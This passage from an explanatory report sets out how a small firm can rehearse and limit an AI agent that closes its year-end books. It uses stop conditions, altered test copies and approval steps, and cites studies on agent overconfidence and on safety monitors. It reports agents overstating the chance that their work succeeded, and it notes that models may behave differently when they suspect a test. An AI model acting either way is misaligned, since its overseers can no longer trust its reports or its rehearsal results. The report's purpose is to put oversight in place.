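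A firm might instead have the agent estimate its chance of success and stop if the estimate is low. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. After reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. Across the three models tested, accepting any work with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failures. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered that to 45%, which is still far too high for a year-end close. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five benchmarks it used.

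Training can improve these estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for correctly predicting whether it would complete a simulated task. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. It mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, which is roughly what a firm wants to know. But the model had trained on many similar tasks, and the result doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of task.

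A separate detector might be more reliable than the agent's own judgement. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a small safety monitor with software that detects inputs unlike the monitor's training data. The combination outperformed a monitor 20 times as large at detecting unsafe behavior, but nobody appears to have tried this approach on unfamiliar office work.

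For now, a firm should write down fixed conditions for stopping and have software enforce as many of them as possible. "Stop if you are unsure" depends on the judgement that these studies found weak, whereas "stop if an invoice needs an account that isn't on this list" does not. The conditions won't cover situations that nobody foresaw, so the limits on damage are still necessary.

The firm must also decide what happens after the agent stops. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that the agent ask for a specific missing fact, make one limited check, or hand the decision to a person and explain what it tried and what remains to be decided. If the agent reported only that the close had failed, the accountant would have to repeat all the work.

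### Updating the written procedure

After each use of the procedure, someone should add what the agent and the staff learned. If a person answers a question this January, the answer should be in the procedure by next January. Trinh and colleagues found that the same models did far better when they had the missing facts from the start, which suggests that these additions could be valuable. The benefit will be smaller in practice than in their study, since some of next year's questions will be new.

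Questions can also point to problems outside the procedure. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) suggests treating frequent refusals as a possible sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly chosen limits on what the agent may do alone.

The update should record the date, the software versions, how long each step took, and any workarounds staff used. It should also remove instructions that no longer apply. The firm should then rerun an old case with the updated instructions, because correcting one rule can break another, as Waymo found with school buses.

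### A small firm's year-end close

The furniture maker's financial year ends on December 31. It wants an agent to close the books, with its outside accountant checking the work.

| Time | What happens | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| October | The accountant checks last year's procedure against the current tax rules, bank and software | The procedure covers every change |
| Early November | The agent closes a copy of last year's books without access to the finished accounts | Every balance matches, or the accountant accepts the difference |
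| Mid-November | The agent closes six altered copies | All six results are correct |
| Late November | During another run, the bank file fails to load and the ledger falsely reports saving an entry | The agent finds both faults or stops |
| Late December | The agent repeats the first replay with the software it will use in January | The result is still correct |
| January, draft | The agent reads the live books, but can only propose entries | The accountant approves every entry over $500 and every change to an earlier year |
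| January, posting | Software posts the approved entries in batches of ten and reads each one back | The totals match the draft after every batch |
| February | The accountant and the owner approve the accounts, and the accountant files them | The agent has no permission to file |
| Throughout | The agent stops if a document is missing, two records differ by more than $100, an entry needs an unlisted account, or a tool fails twice | The accountant answers and adds the answer to the procedure |

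The altered copies test different abilities. In some, the agent should reach a new figure; in others, it should reach the old one despite a distraction; and in two, it should stop.

| Change to last year's books | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add a $3,000 repair bill for December that arrived on January 9 | Profit before tax falls by $3,000 |
| Raise the yearly depreciation on $40,000 of machinery from 20% to 25% | Profit before tax falls by $2,000 |
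| Enter one customer's payment twice | The agent removes the duplicate, and the accounts match the originals |
| Rename two columns in the bank file | The accounts match the originals |
| Remove the December bank statement | The agent asks for it |
| Supply two stock counts that disagree by $4,000 | The agent asks which is right |

If the agent fails in November, the accountant still has time to plan a manual close. Even if all nine rehearsals go well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 28%, and that calculation assumes the rehearsals are independent, which they are not. The rehearsals are mainly for finding faults, so the firm should keep the accountant's approval however well they go.

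### Costs and objections

Rehearsals can cause damage. Communications of the ACM reports that Google's drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Google requires a plan for reversing every test, has a central team watch all the tests in progress, and exempts services it already knows would fail. A small firm has little reason to break its live systems, since it can learn most of what it needs from copies of them.

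Copies differ from the live system, though, and Google acknowledges that this makes some of its tests less realistic. The furniture maker's January draft partly solves this, because the agent can read the live books but not change them. The first small batch of real entries then tests changes to the live books, which a copy can't reproduce.

An agent may also behave differently in a rehearsal, because models sometimes suspect that they are being tested.

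Approvals and other safeguards slow work down. Xu's full system ran at about a seventh of the speed of one without safeguards, and when the record-keeping failed, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. However, a simple permissions check blocked all 100 unauthorised actions without slowing the system. Speed matters less for rare work. If the furniture maker's close has 60 entries and each takes two minutes to approve, the accountant spends two hours a year approving them. Approving 10,000 routine jobs at the same rate would take 333 hours.

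The most serious objection for a small firm is the price. If the two full replays cost $400 each, mostly for the accountant's time, and the other seven runs cost $50 each, the rehearsals cost $1,150 in total. With $20,000 at stake, they are worth the money if they lower the chance of a failed close by about six percentage points. But if the accountant would do the whole close for $1,500, using the agent would save only $350 before the cost of the January approvals, and the firm would do better to leave the job to the accountant. An accountancy practice with 300 similar clients could reuse most of the altered cases and spread their cost across all of those clients.
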